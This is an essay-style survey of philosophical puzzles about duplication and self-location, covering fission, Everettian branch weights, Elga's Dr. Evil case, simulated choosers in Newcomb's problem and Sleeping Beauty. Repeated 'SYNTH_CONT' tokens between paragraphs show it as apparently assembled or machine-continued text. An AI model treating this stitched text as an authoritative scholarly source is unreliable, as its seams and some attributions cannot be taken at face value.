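Derek Parfit's work on fission is the usual starting point for choosing between these rules. Noonan sets out the argument in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics* (2023). Surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both of the people who wake have his memories and character. They are two people, so they can't both be him, and neither has the better claim. Parfit concludes that the man has ceased to exist. Yet if the surgeons had destroyed one half and transplanted the other, he would have survived. It would be absurd for him to ask them to destroy half of his brain so that he would survive. Parfit therefore argues that psychological continuity, rather than identity, is what matters to us in survival, and the man has that continuity with both successors.

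If Anna's relation to each successor contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, it is natural for her to care about each as much as she would about a single future self. She then adds up the values of their lives, gets 6 and accepts. But Parfit's view doesn't strictly require this. Greaves (2003) points out in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* that the view gives Anna a reason to care about all her successors without settling how to weigh one against another. She could instead divide one person's worth of concern between them and get the average.

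Averaging looks bad in a case that Noonan takes from Jacob Ross. A man can have an operation that leaves one successor, who will suffer ten years of torture, or an operation that leaves two, one of whom will suffer ten years and the other nine. If he averages, he should prefer the second operation, because the average is 9.5 years. But the second operation would only add another victim. Adding the years gives ten for the first operation and nineteen for the second, which seems much closer to the truth.

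Adding up the value of successors' lives leads to trouble when those lives are barely worth living. Anna would have to give up a single future worth 10 for eleven successors with lives worth 1 each. A similar problem arises in population ethics about creating extra people. Some philosophers respond with person-affecting views, which typically imply that we never have to create anyone. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley (2024) argues that such views either face the same kind of problem in fission cases or turn out not to be very person-affecting.

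Lewis wanted to keep the commonsense idea that what matters is one's own survival. He held that a person is a series of stages connected by psychological continuity, and that two people can share their early stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view, if Anna accepts, two people have been sitting in her chair all evening. Both survive the night, and one goes on to the good life and the other to the bad one.

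If each of the two should then treat her future as a fair coin toss, we are back to the average. Ross argues similarly against Lewis's view. In his version, a coin decides which successor gets nine years, so a self-interested person can expect 9.5 years if he splits and ten if he doesn't. Noonan replies that before the split there is no single person to have this expectation. Two people share every thought and can only think of themselves as "we". Splitting makes no one's life better and adds a second life that isn't worth living, so they have no reason to choose it.

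That seems a good answer to Ross, but it helps Anna less. In her case, one of the two women does better than 5 and the other would be better off with no life at all, so knowing that there are two of them doesn't settle whether "we" should accept.

If Anna thinks instead that she goes wherever her body goes, she has one successor, and the duplicate is another woman with her memories. Then she only needs to ask which life her body will get. She may still care about the duplicate as she would about a sister, but not out of self-interest. This answer works only if bodies don't divide. Sider (1996), in *All the World's a Stage*, notes that any relation that can branch, including bodily continuity, will produce the same kind of problem.

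Unequal weights make the most sense if continuity comes in degrees, as Lewis thought. He represented the degree by a number from 0 to 1. Suppose that one of the women who wake remembers Anna's whole life and the other remembers half, and that Anna gives them weights of 1 and 0.5. These weights can't be probabilities, because they don't add up to one. If the first woman gets the good life, being copied is worth 10 − 2 = 8. If the second gets it, being copied is worth 5 − 4 = 1.

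### Is being copied a gamble?

In *Duplication versus probability* (2018), Armstrong argues against treating Anna's case as an even chance of waking up as either woman, even though the average of 3 is also the expected value of a fair bet between 10 and −4. In his example, a messenger with urgent news for his general falls into a deep hole. He can pull a lever that will create a duplicate of him outside, or he can break the lever open and try to climb out on its wiring, with a 50% chance of success. If his goal is to get the message delivered, he should pull the lever, because then someone is sure to deliver it.

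If duplication were a 50% chance of being outside, pulling the lever and taking a bet at even odds would be equally good. But if having a messenger outside is worth 1 and having one only in the hole is worth 0, the bet is worth 0.5 and pulling the lever is worth 1. Armstrong remarks that an agent who treated duplication as a bet and still pulled the lever would violate the independence axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected utility.

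This shows that duplication is not a gamble for someone who cares about the message. Armstrong allows that some selfish agents will treat duplication and a gamble alike, and Anna may be one of them. He argues differently against her, saying that "where will I end up?" has no answer. Everything is known in advance: there will be one man in the hole and one outside, and both will remember wondering where they would end up. He also asks what happens if the lever makes one copy at once and a million more five seconds later. If the messenger has a probability of being outside, it is hard to say what that probability should be during those five seconds.

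One commenter replied that nobody thinks duplication and chance are exactly the same, but that they share something important. If we duplicate a person repeatedly and show each duplicate a different result every time, nearly all the duplicates end up with a record that looks random. This is true of what the duplicates will remember, but it doesn't give the original person anything to be unsure about before the first duplication.

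McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate whether there could be an answer after all. They imagine someone who learns that, when she next falls asleep, researchers will scan and simulate her, perhaps in many slightly different copies. Should she expect to wake up in the simulation, and if so, as which copy? Physics can predict how many copies there will be and where, but it gives no probability for her waking as any particular one.

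One of the two authors defends algorithmic idealism, a theory on which there is such a chance. On this theory, a person at a moment is just a pattern of information, x, and there is an objective chance P(y | x) that she will next be the pattern y. Roughly, the chance is higher when a short computer program could produce x followed by y, so futures that continue her past in a regular way are more likely. He says a person should expect to wake up in some kinds of simulation but not in others. If he is right, Anna faces a gamble, though not necessarily a fair one. Going by her own expected experience, she should accept if her chance of waking to the good life is above 9/14.

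The other author, a realist about the physical world, asks what these chances are chances of. If a man's brain is divided, the theory gives him a chance of about one half of becoming each successor. Perhaps a self passes into one of them, but then the other has no self, and no one could ever tell which one that is. Perhaps, as Parfit thought, a self is only a series of connected mental states. But those states are usually connected through a continuous physical world, which the idealist does not accept as fundamental.

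The idealist answers that no self does any jumping. If we duplicate a woman called Alice n times over, we get 2ⁿ conscious people, and no fact about the world singles out one of them as what happened to Alice. He treats "what will happen to me next?" as a basic question that he need not define in other terms, and he points out that physicists use quantum probabilities without agreeing on what they are. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because physicists can check quantum probabilities against records that everyone can see, while he concedes that outsiders can't verify his own probabilities in cases of duplication. Even if Anna were certain to wake to the good life, she might still refuse because of what would happen to the other woman.

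### Successors in quantum branching

The most developed work on choosing for several successors comes from the philosophy of physics. On the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality with its own version of the experimenter. Wallace (2026) remarks in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* that the dividing people whom Parfit and Lewis discussed would then be everywhere. Each result has a weight, the squared size of a quantity called its amplitude, and the weights add up to one. Textbook quantum mechanics treats these weights as probabilities, a principle known as the Born rule, but if every result happens, it is unclear what there is to be uncertain about.

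Simon Saunders argues that an experimenter, again called Alice, should still be uncertain. Before she measures the spin of a particle, she can't expect to have no experience or to see "up" and "down" at once, so she must expect to see one of them without knowing which. Greaves answers that Alice should expect to see each, though not both together, because she will have one successor who sees "up" and another who sees "down". Asking which of the two she will really see assumes that she has only one successor. Real uncertainty arises only after the measurement, when each successor can wonder which one she is until she looks at the dial.

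Greaves proposes that the weights measure how much Alice should care about each successor. In her example, someone decides whether to sign a form before a spin measurement. If she signs, her "up" successor has to eat olives, which she hates, and her "down" successor gets chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. Suppose chocolate is worth 1, nothing 0 and olives −1, and the "down" branch has weight a. Signing is worth a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1, so she should sign if a is more than one half. The arithmetic is the same as for a bet, but a measures how much she should care about her "down" successor, not how uncertain she is about the result.

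David Deutsch and Wallace proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms must care about her successors in proportion to their weight. One axiom is that she doesn't mind how an apparatus measures a quantity, so long as the quantity, the state of the system and the stakes are the same. Greaves thinks this is hard to justify for an agent with no uncertainty. One apparatus might create two branches and another a hundred, and an agent who cares equally about all her successors would mind the difference. Greaves ends up accepting care in proportion to weight as something close to a basic principle.

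She and Wallace agree that caring equally about every branch is not a real alternative, because there is no such thing as the number of branches. A description of the world at one scale may have 100 branches where a finer one has 10,000, and the ratio of one kind of branch to another may change greatly. Suppose Anna's two lives depended on a quantum measurement. If we count one branch for each result, the average is (10 − 4)/2 = 3. If a finer description divides the bad branch into three, the average drops to (10 − 12)/4 = −0.5, and if it divides the good one instead, the average rises to (30 − 4)/4 = 6.5. Weighting the branches avoids this dependence on the description, because the weight of a branch is the sum of the weights of its parts.

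In an unpublished paper, *Three kinds of branching universe* (2005), Wallace argues that counting would fail even if the number of branches were definite, though he says he may no longer fully endorse the paper. Suppose a coin toss splits the world in two, and a second toss then splits only the heads branch. Counting after the first toss gives heads a share of 1/2, but counting after the second gives it 2/3, because two of the three branches had heads on the first toss. A single three-way split could produce the same three branches, and an agent who cares only about what her successors end up with should value the two processes equally.

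The argument from indefinite branch numbers does not apply in Anna's laboratory, where there are plainly two women. Anna can therefore count her successors, which an Everettian can't, but she has no quantum weights or other physical measure that she could use instead to decide how much to care about each.

### Caring about the whole spread

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, doubts that a rational agent has to use a weighted sum. If all the branches are real, the agent can have preferences about all of them together, including how good and bad fortune are distributed among them.

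He imagines that a shark has bitten off his right leg. A hospital offers to copy his left leg and attach the copy, with a small risk that things will go wrong, and he agrees. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward with no legs. He is much less happy about this. Being certain that he will be the one with two legs doesn't help, and neither does hearing that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight.

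According to Price, we normally ignore unlikely misfortunes because we are confident that nobody will suffer them. If the operation carries a small risk and goes well, the version of Price with no legs never exists. In a branching world that man does exist, and a low weight doesn't make his loss less real. Defenders of the weights need to explain why Price should care less about him.

Someone who thinks like this may choose by the standards we use to divide things fairly between people. She might refuse to let any successor fall below a certain level to give the others modest gains, but accept a lottery in which most of them lose a little money and one becomes rich. Price also gives the example of a parent who can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. No child does worse under the second will, but many people would think it less just.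 A parent who prefers the first will for this reason violates dominance, the rule that an option is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one.

Greaves replies that fairness is about different people, whereas all the successors are the agent herself. Price answers that in decision theory the only self that counts is the one choosing, and she can care about whatever she likes. A dying man can choose for the good of a group of children, and learning that he will be reincarnated as one of them need not change his choice.

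Wallace discusses a similar case from Elga, who suggests that someone might want to be a physicist in some branches and a musician in others, even if she slightly prefers physics. Wallace says that we can often include such preferences in a fuller description of the outcomes. For example, someone who likes one friend better might still prefer to toss a coin for which friend gets the last piece of chocolate, because she wants it to go to one of them fairly. That fairness is part of what happens whichever way the coin lands, but the variety in Elga's case isn't part of what happens in any one branch. To include it, we would have to describe all the branches together.

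Anna can do this because the outcome of accepting is one world with two later women in it, which she can value as a whole that evening. She might refuse any arrangement that leaves a successor with a life worse than nothing. Then she would turn down the researchers' offer even if she cared 99 times as much about the luckier woman, which would make the weighted value 9.86. She could still take an ordinary bet with a 99% chance of 10 and a 1% chance of −4, because nobody would be living the bad life if she won.

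## Choosing when one may be a duplicate or a simulation

On the evening before the copying, Anna knew who she was and had to decide how much the lives of two later women should count. After the copying, each woman had only one life to consider but didn't know which one it was. In Elga's best-known example, someone in this position has ten minutes to decide.

Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth with a bomb. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force saying that it has made a duplicate of him, Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, so he is reading the message too. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him otherwise. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

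He might reply that he is Dr. Evil, that nobody can reach him, and that he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. But Dup would say the same thing just as confidently and be wrong. Elga concludes that the man reading the message should be unsure which of the two he is and should surrender.

### When surrender pays

The second conclusion depends on what the man wants. Suppose that torture costs him 100, that losing his conquest costs him 10, and that he cares only about his own fate:

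| | He is Dr. Evil | He is Dup |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | −10 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | −100 |

Dup has no bomb, so he loses nothing by surrendering. Let p be the man's credence that he is Dup. Surrendering is then worth −10(1 − p) and refusing is worth −100p, so he should surrender if p is above 1/11. If he thinks he is equally likely to be either man, surrendering is worth −5 and refusing −50. The other man's choice doesn't affect these values, so causal and evidential decision theory agree.

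Now suppose he cares only about whether the attack goes ahead. If he is Dr. Evil, surrendering stops it and leaves him worse off by 10. If he is Dup, surrendering has no effect on the attack, and he doesn't mind the torture. Refusing is therefore better by 10(1 − p), and he never has a reason to surrender, however sure he is that he is Dup. Refusing looks even better under evidential decision theory, because if the two men think alike, even Dup can treat his own refusal as evidence that the real attack will go ahead.

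A more humane villain might think Dup's torture equally bad whether or not he is Dup. His preferences are non-indexical, but according to causal decision theory he has the same threshold as the selfish man, because he can prevent the torture only if he is Dup. According to evidential decision theory, if the two decisions are perfectly linked, he should compare the loss of 10 if both men surrender with the loss of 100 if both refuse. He should therefore surrender whatever his credence that he is Dup.

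In general, let D(c) be the value of surrendering minus the value of refusing for someone at center c. He should surrender if the average of D(c), weighted by his credence in each center, is above zero. His credence about where he is can affect the choice only if D differs between centers, either because he values the result differently or because the act has different effects. Even then, it may not affect the choice. For the man who cares only about the attack, D is −10 at one center and 0 at the other under causal decision theory, so surrendering is never better, whatever his credence.

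### Elga's argument for equal credence

Elga calls two centered worlds similar if they belong to the same possible world and the individuals at their centers can't tell their states apart from the inside. His principle of Indifference is that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence. It gives the selfish Dr. Evil a p of 1/2, far above the 1/11 he needs.

The principle applies only to centers in the same world. It doesn't require anyone to take seriously the idea that she is a brain in a vat in another possible world. Elga thinks a principle that gave equal credence to indistinguishable centers in different worlds would be absurd, since one world may be much less plausible than another.

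Elga argues that Dr. Evil's memories of being Dr. Evil don't show that he isn't the duplicate. He compares Dr. Evil to O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car overnight and knows he will wake at one o'clock and again at two, having forgotten the first waking. When O'Leary wakes and remembers no earlier waking, he shouldn't conclude that it is one o'clock, because he would remember none at two o'clock either. Dr. Evil can likewise trust his memories as a record of Dr. Evil's childhood, but not as evidence that the childhood was his own.

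This may show that he should be unsure, but not that he should be exactly 50% confident. For that, Elga returns to Al, whom researchers duplicate overnight, and adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it and make the duplicate however it lands. When Al wakes, he could be at any of four centers: Al after heads (HA), the duplicate after heads (HD), Al after tails (TA) or the duplicate after tails (TD). Elga makes three claims about his credence in heads, H:

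P(H) = 0.1

P(H | HA or TA) = 0.1

P(H | HA or TD) = 0.1

The first claim matches the coin's known chance. Under the second, learning that he is Al would not change his credence in heads. The second and third together imply that TA and TD are equally likely, because HA has a tenth of the combined credence when paired with either one. Tails has a credence of 0.9, so TA and TD get 0.45 each. HA then gets 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for HD. His credence that he is Al is therefore 0.05 + 0.45, or one half.

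The third claim is the controversial one. To support it, Elga describes a case called Coma, in which the researchers let only one man wake, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. The man who wakes knows that he is at HA or TD. Elga says he should still give heads 10%, because he already knew that someone would wake in this state however the coin landed. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would be sure of heads. But the duplicate would be equally sure, and the duplicate would be the one to wake nine times out of ten.

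Elga admits he is uncomfortable that this reasoning could make the fate of the Earth depend on a "brain race." Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his battlestation with brains in vats, all in the same state as his own and set to be tortured if they surrendered. With the values used above and equal credences, he would need only one such brain. Surrendering would then risk a loss of 10 if he is Dr. Evil and 100 if he is the brain, while refusing would risk a loss of 100 if he is Dup. The Force could respond by making a second duplicate, and after that whichever side had made more copies would win.

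### Is there a right credence?

Does Coma really support equal credence? Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that the reasoning is circular. They let Al start with any credence a that he is Al, and apply Bayes' theorem to what he learns in Coma:

P(H | HA or TD) = 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a))

If a is 0.5, this comes to 0.1, as Elga says. If a is 0.9, it comes to 0.5. A man who is fairly sure he is Al should become more confident of heads when he wakes, because in Coma Al wakes only after heads. The third claim therefore holds only if a is 0.5, which is what Elga wanted to prove.

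That doesn't quite refute Elga. The premises of any valid argument can't all be true unless the conclusion is, and he offers Coma as a case we can judge on its own. If a is 0.9, the man who wakes will always give heads a credence of one half, even though everybody knew beforehand that its chance was 10%. Many people will find that hard to accept, but those who accept it can keep an unequal credence without contradicting themselves, so Elga hasn't shown that logic rules it out. Azhar and colleagues still think equal credence is a reasonable default, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender. With the losses used here, he should do so even if he is 90% sure he is Dr. Evil, since 0.1 is more than 1/11.

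Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, also rejects the default. He distinguishes risk, where we have good reason to assign a particular probability, from uncertainty, where we don't. A spin of a fair roulette wheel is risky, and a nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain. Weatherson thinks Dr. Evil's identity is uncertain, and that Elga turns Dr. Evil's ignorance into a precise guide to action.

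Weatherson represents uncertainty by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Dr. Evil could then treat the two possibilities alike without giving each 0.5, for example by giving each a range from 0.2 to 0.8. This range doesn't change the selfish Dr. Evil's choice, because every probability in it is above 1/11. If he gives each possibility the full range from 0 to 1, surrender is better under some of the probabilities and refusal under others, so he needs a further rule to choose between them.

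On this view, the coin in Coma can become uncertain too. Weatherson imagines that Mack rolls a die to choose which of six horses to back. Jane, who knows nothing about horses, starts with a clear probability of 1/6 that the die landed on two. She then learns that Mack has won, so she knows that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won, and she has no idea how likely that was. Similarly, the man who wakes in Coma learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. He has no reason to raise or lower his credence in heads, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to keep it at exactly 10%.

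Weatherson also argues that if there are infinitely many duplicates with serial numbers, equal credence gives each number a probability of zero, although each duplicate is certain to have some number. This violates countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities, even an infinite list of them, add up to the probability that one of them holds.

Builes gives the fullest defense in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*. He says the principle can be restricted to finite cases, though he would rather give up countable additivity. He also thinks ranges of credence are as arbitrary as unequal credences. If two duplicates are in two indistinguishable rooms, he sees no reason for either to adopt a range from 0.317 to 0.753 rather than one from 0.292 to 0.819. The full range from 0 to 1 avoids that problem, but then, on the usual interpretation, neither duplicate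 is more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that she is in the first room.

Builes argues that nothing could favor one center over the other. Both centers belong to the same world, so the theory is the same whichever of them one occupies, and a preference for simpler theories can't decide between them. Unequal credences also lead to an odd disagreement. Suppose that someone will torture the woman in the second room, and that each woman is confident she is in the first. Each then expects the other to suffer, although they have the same evidence and have reasoned in the same way.

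Adlam argues that the lack of reasons counts against the principle. When we give each side of a die a probability of 1/6, we are guessing about the process that produces the result, and we can test that guess by rolling the die. No process places a person at one center or another, so there is no similar guess to make or test. Adlam concludes that a purely self-locating credence can take any value consistent with the laws of probability. She doesn't see disagreement between duplicates as a problem, because it shows that one of them is wrong only if there is a correct credence.

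Adlam grants that the man who wakes in Coma should give heads 10%, which Azhar and colleagues deny unless he already has equal credences. His two possible centers are in different worlds, so the chance of the coin can settle his credence. But before he learned that he was at HA or TD, he was also unsure between centers in the same world. Adlam denies that his conditional credence at that earlier point has to match the credence he should have in Coma. She therefore objects to a different step of Elga's argument than Azhar and colleagues do.

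Adlam thinks that, in decisions, these credences represent how much an agent cares about each copy, and that no further question about credence remains once the agent has chosen a goal. In one of her examples, researchers make five copies of a woman, number them 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feed them in proportion to their numbers for a year while they are in a coma. Each copy then bets on her own number before she can find out how heavy she is. If the copies want as many of them as possible to win, they should all bet on 1, because two of them have that number. If they care about each copy in proportion to her mass, they should all bet on 10, provided that the heaviest copy weighs more than the two lightest together.

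For Dr. Evil, 1/11 would then be the share of his concern that Dup must receive before surrender is worthwhile. This fits someone who divides his concern between two men, but it is a strange description of a selfish villain who wants to avoid being tortured himself, whichever man he is. He could decide to care only about the man on the moon, but if he is Dup, the torture will hurt just as much. Adlam may be right that nothing proves p is one half, but that gives Dr. Evil little reason to feel safe.

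### When most of one's duplicates are deluded

Elga's principle has consequences beyond cases involving mad scientists. He repeats a story of Hartry Field's in which a maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that they are all running a program called "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If the man is confident that many of these brains are in the same state as he is, then under the principle he should be confident that he is one of them.

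Scientific theories could put us in a similar position. Some cosmological theories predict huge numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form by random fluctuation and have a moment's experience before they disappear. Most of the individuals with exactly my evidence might then be Boltzmann brains or, on other theories, computer simulations. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, point out that giving equal credence to being each of these individuals would then rule out the most comfortable view, that the theory is correct and I am an ordinary person. I would have to reject a theory that ordinary scientific methods support or conclude that I am massively deluded.

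They explore an alternative that gives less credence to centers whose occupants are massively deceived. With a discount factor of 0.1, a deceived center gets a tenth as much credence as an undeceived one in the same world. If Dup counts as deceived, Dr. Evil's credence that he is Dup is 0.1/1.1, or 1/11. With the losses used above, he would then be indifferent between the two options.

Biased credences can conflict with ordinary chances. In one of their examples, an undeceived person lives in a green room on Monday and dies that night. Someone then tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a new person appears on Tuesday in a white room under green light and is deceived about its color. If it lands tails, the new person appears in a green room. Suppose we give each result half the total probability, divide each half among the people who would exist, and discount the deceived one. Someone who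 knows that it is Monday should then be 20/31, or about 65%, confident that the fair coin will land heads that night.

Dogramaci and colleagues can avoid this result by reserving some initial probability for never having existed. They have more trouble with a person who has her eyes closed and knows that she is about to see a wall that looks red. There is a tiny chance that it will look red only because of trick lighting. If being fooled by the light counts as deception, they must discount the center where that happens once she opens her eyes. She can therefore become more confident that the lighting is normal just by looking, although she already knew what she would see. They don't have a satisfying account of deception that discounts Boltzmann brains without also discounting the trick-lighting center.

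Defenders of equal credence have answers to some of the skeptical arguments. In *Why I Am Not a Boltzmann Brain*, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2025) argued that even evidence of a vast number of Boltzmann duplicates doesn't confirm that one is a Boltzmann brain. They had earlier argued that equal credence has absurd consequences, but in this paper they concede that critics have answered those arguments, except for the skeptical threat that everyone already expected. Builes accepts that the threat is real but thinks its size depends on the nature of time. On his reading of the equal-credence principle, if only the present exists, then Boltzmann brains in the far future aren't in the same possible world as we are, so the principle doesn't tell us to give equal credence to being one of them.

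These worries matter less for decisions than for beliefs. Adlam observes that most Boltzmann brains would not last long enough to enjoy the winnings from a bet. If nothing I do as a Boltzmann brain affects anything I care about, D is zero at those centers, and even a very high credence that I am one does not change my choices. A simulated agent's choices can still matter if the simulation lasts longer or if someone outside is watching what the agent does.

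### A predictor who simulates the chooser

In Newcomb's problem, a person can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. Causal decision theory usually recommends taking both boxes, because her choice can't change what is in them. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do so nearly always find the $1,000,000.

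Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that to predict a person's choice with 99.99% accuracy, a predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts in detail. If a simulation of a conscious person is itself conscious, as functionalists about the mind believe, then someone thinking about the boxes can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Neal finds it strange that several writers, including Lewis, described prediction by replica without noticing this.

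If she is the real person, she is choosing which boxes to take. If she is the simulation, she is deciding whether the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the real person's box. Neal sets out what the real person receives, depending on what the other one chooses:

| | Real; simulation takes one | Real; simulation takes both | Simulated; real person takes one | Simulated; real person takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
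| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Neal gives her a credence of 1/2 that she is the simulation and assumes that she wants the real person to have the money either way. The expected gain from taking one box is then

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

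So causal decision theory recommends taking one box, as it would for any credence above 1/1001 that she is the simulation. Evidential decision theory recommends the same, but it puts the gain at nearly $999,000 when prediction is almost perfect, because it also counts her choice as evidence of what the other one chooses.

Now suppose that she cares only about herself. The simulation will presumably end soon after it chooses, and it never gets any of the money. Her choice therefore makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, so she should decide as if she were the real person. The causal argument for taking one box no longer applies, and taking both is better by an expected $500. This is the reverse of Dr. Evil's case, where credence about location mattered to the villain who cared about his own fate but not to the one who cared about the attack. Here it matters to someone who cares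 about the real person, because she can do the most for that person if she is the simulation.

Neal thinks it would be bizarre for the simulation not to care about the real person, and doubts that such indifference is coherent. He argues that who someone is changes from minute to minute, so a person who cared only about herself, and not about people who closely resemble her, would have no reason to care about her own future. That doesn't seem to follow. A selfish person can care about her future because it will develop from her present, and the real person's future doesn't develop from the simulation in that way. Lewis's example of the gods suggests that purely indexical preferences are coherent, even if most people who found themselves in a simulation would have some sympathy for the person outside.

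More simulations make it more likely that the chooser is one of them, but they can also make her choice matter less. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and predicts whatever most of them choose. The chooser then has a credence of 3/4 that she is a simulation. But if she is sure that all the others will take one box, her choice can't change the prediction, and under causal decision theory she should take both. If everyone reasoned like this, they would all lose the million. Neal's solution is for each of them to take one box with a probability of about 99.983%. The real person's expected payoff is then eight cents higher than if they all took one box for certain.

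Neal doesn't think any of this helps evidential decision theory. In a realistic version of the problem, a predictor might reach 80% accuracy using statistics about different kinds of people, without simulating anyone. The chooser would then know she was real, and Neal argues that she should take both boxes. He also concedes that the simulated version may not count as Newcomb's problem, because the chooser can't be sure that she decides after the predictor has filled the boxes.

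It isn't clear that anyone could simulate a human this well. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and nobody knows whether a rougher one would reliably make the same choice. An artificial intelligence on an ordinary digital computer would be much easier to predict. The predictor could copy its exact state and run the copy on a faster machine, in the same artificial surroundings, before the original chose.

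Neal treats this as a separate problem and doesn't assume that the right choice for an AI is the same as for a human. One difficulty is whether identical runs on two computers produce one conscious being or two. If they produce two, he asks whether a single computer that performs every operation twice, to catch hardware errors, would also produce two. If they produce one, he asks whether a barely visible color difference in one run's surroundings would be enough to produce two. A credence of 1/2 in being the simulation makes sense only if there are two beings.

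## Credences and bets in Sleeping Beauty

Sleeping Beauty knows that she is at one of three possible wakings, one after heads and two after tails. Philosophers disagree about how she should divide her credence among them, and several have tried to settle the question by asking which bets she should take.

The three possible wakings are H1 (Monday after heads), T1 (Monday after tails) and T2 (Tuesday after tails). A thirder assigns each a credence of 1/3, while a halfer assigns 1/2 to H1 and 1/4 each to T1 and T2.

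### The case for each answer

Elga argues for 1/3 in two steps. First, T1 and T2 belong to the same world and feel the same, so by the principle of equal credence they are equally likely. Second, he points out that the researchers need the coin only to decide whether to wake Beauty on Tuesday, so they could just as well toss it after she wakes on Monday. Suppose they do, and someone tells her before the toss that it is Monday. She is then at H1 or T1, depending on how a fair coin will land, so Elga concludes that she should give heads 1/2. If H1 and T1 are equally likely once she knows it is Monday, they must also have been equally likely before she knew. All three wakings therefore get the same credence, 1/3.

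A quicker argument appeals to frequencies. If the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads. But the coin would also land heads in about half of the experiments. As Armstrong observes, counting wakings gives the thirder's answer, and counting experiments gives the halfer's.

In a 2001 reply to Elga, Lewis defended a credence of 1/2 in heads. On Sunday, Beauty rightly gives heads that credence, and she knows that she will wake at least once without being able to tell what day it is. When she wakes, she learns nothing that bears on the coin, so her credence should stay at 1/2.

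Elga agrees that she learns nothing new about the world. In his view, her credence changes because the day has become relevant to how the coin landed. On waking, she thinks heads has a probability of 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and her credence in heads is the weighted average:

(2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 0) = 1/3

This has an odd consequence, which Elga accepts. On Sunday, Beauty is certain that on Monday she will assign heads a credence of 1/3, without having become irrational or learned anything about the world in between. We would normally expect her to adopt that credence straight away, but Elga thinks she should stay at 1/2 until she wakes.

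Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, gives an everyday example that seems to favor Lewis. A woman alone at home watches a film she knows by heart. As it plays, she learns that time has passed but nothing else she couldn't have predicted, and it would be strange for this to change her beliefs about what the world is like. Titelbaum still rejects the general claim that learning only where or when one is can never justify such a change. He develops a formal theory of how to update beliefs like "it is sunny today", whose truth depends on when one has them, and uses it to argue that Beauty should become less confident of heads when she wakes. His argument doesn't rely on frequencies, bets or equal credence.

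Lewis has an odd consequence of his own to accept. If Beauty starts with the halfer's credences and learns that it is Monday, ordinary conditionalization gives

P(H1 | Monday) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

So if the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, Beauty should be 2/3 confident, before the toss, that a fair coin will land heads. Lewis accepted this, but other halfers don't. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2006) argues that both usual positions are mistaken and proposes a hybrid, on which Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 when she wakes and stays at 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. People who hold this combination are often called double halfers. They avoid Lewis's result but have to explain why Beauty shouldn't update in the ordinary way.

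### Two general rules

Each of the original answers follows from a rule that also covers other cases. Armstrong states both. Under the self-sampling assumption, an observer keeps the ordinary probability of each world, and then reasons as if someone had picked her at random from the observers who actually exist in that world. Under the self-indication assumption, she reasons as if someone had picked her at random from all the observers who might exist, given what she knows. (Bostrom used the second name more narrowly. What Armstrong calls the self-indication assumption is Bostrom's version combined with self-sampling.)

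The self-sampling assumption needs a reference class, which settles who counts as an observer for the purpose of the random pick. Armstrong uses all of Beauty's wakings in the experiment. Let P(w) be the ordinary probability of world w and N(w) the number of wakings in it. When Beauty first wakes, her credence in w should be

- self-sampling: P(w)
- self-indication: P(w)·N(w) / Σ P(w′)·N(w′)

where the sum runs over all the worlds she thinks possible. With one waking after heads and two after tails, these rules give heads 1/2 and 1/3. They come apart much further if tails leads to 1,000 wakings. Under self-indication, Beauty should then be almost certain of tails when she wakes, with a credence of only 1/1001 in heads. Under self-sampling she stays at 1/2, but if she learns that this is her first waking, she should be 1000/1001 confident that the coin will land heads, even if nobody has tossed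 it. It is hard to be comfortable with either.

Titelbaum's variant, Technicolor Beauty, poses a problem for double halfers. A friend of Beauty's rolls a die. If the result is odd, he puts red paper in her room on Monday and blue on Tuesday. If it is even, he reverses the order. Suppose she wakes and sees red. She can rule out heads with an even roll, because she would then have woken only on Monday and seen blue. The other three combinations of coin and die results were initially equally likely, and only one of them has heads. A halfer who simply drops the worlds that her evidence excludes must now give heads a credence of 1/3.

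| Credence in heads | On waking | Told it is Monday | Sees red paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
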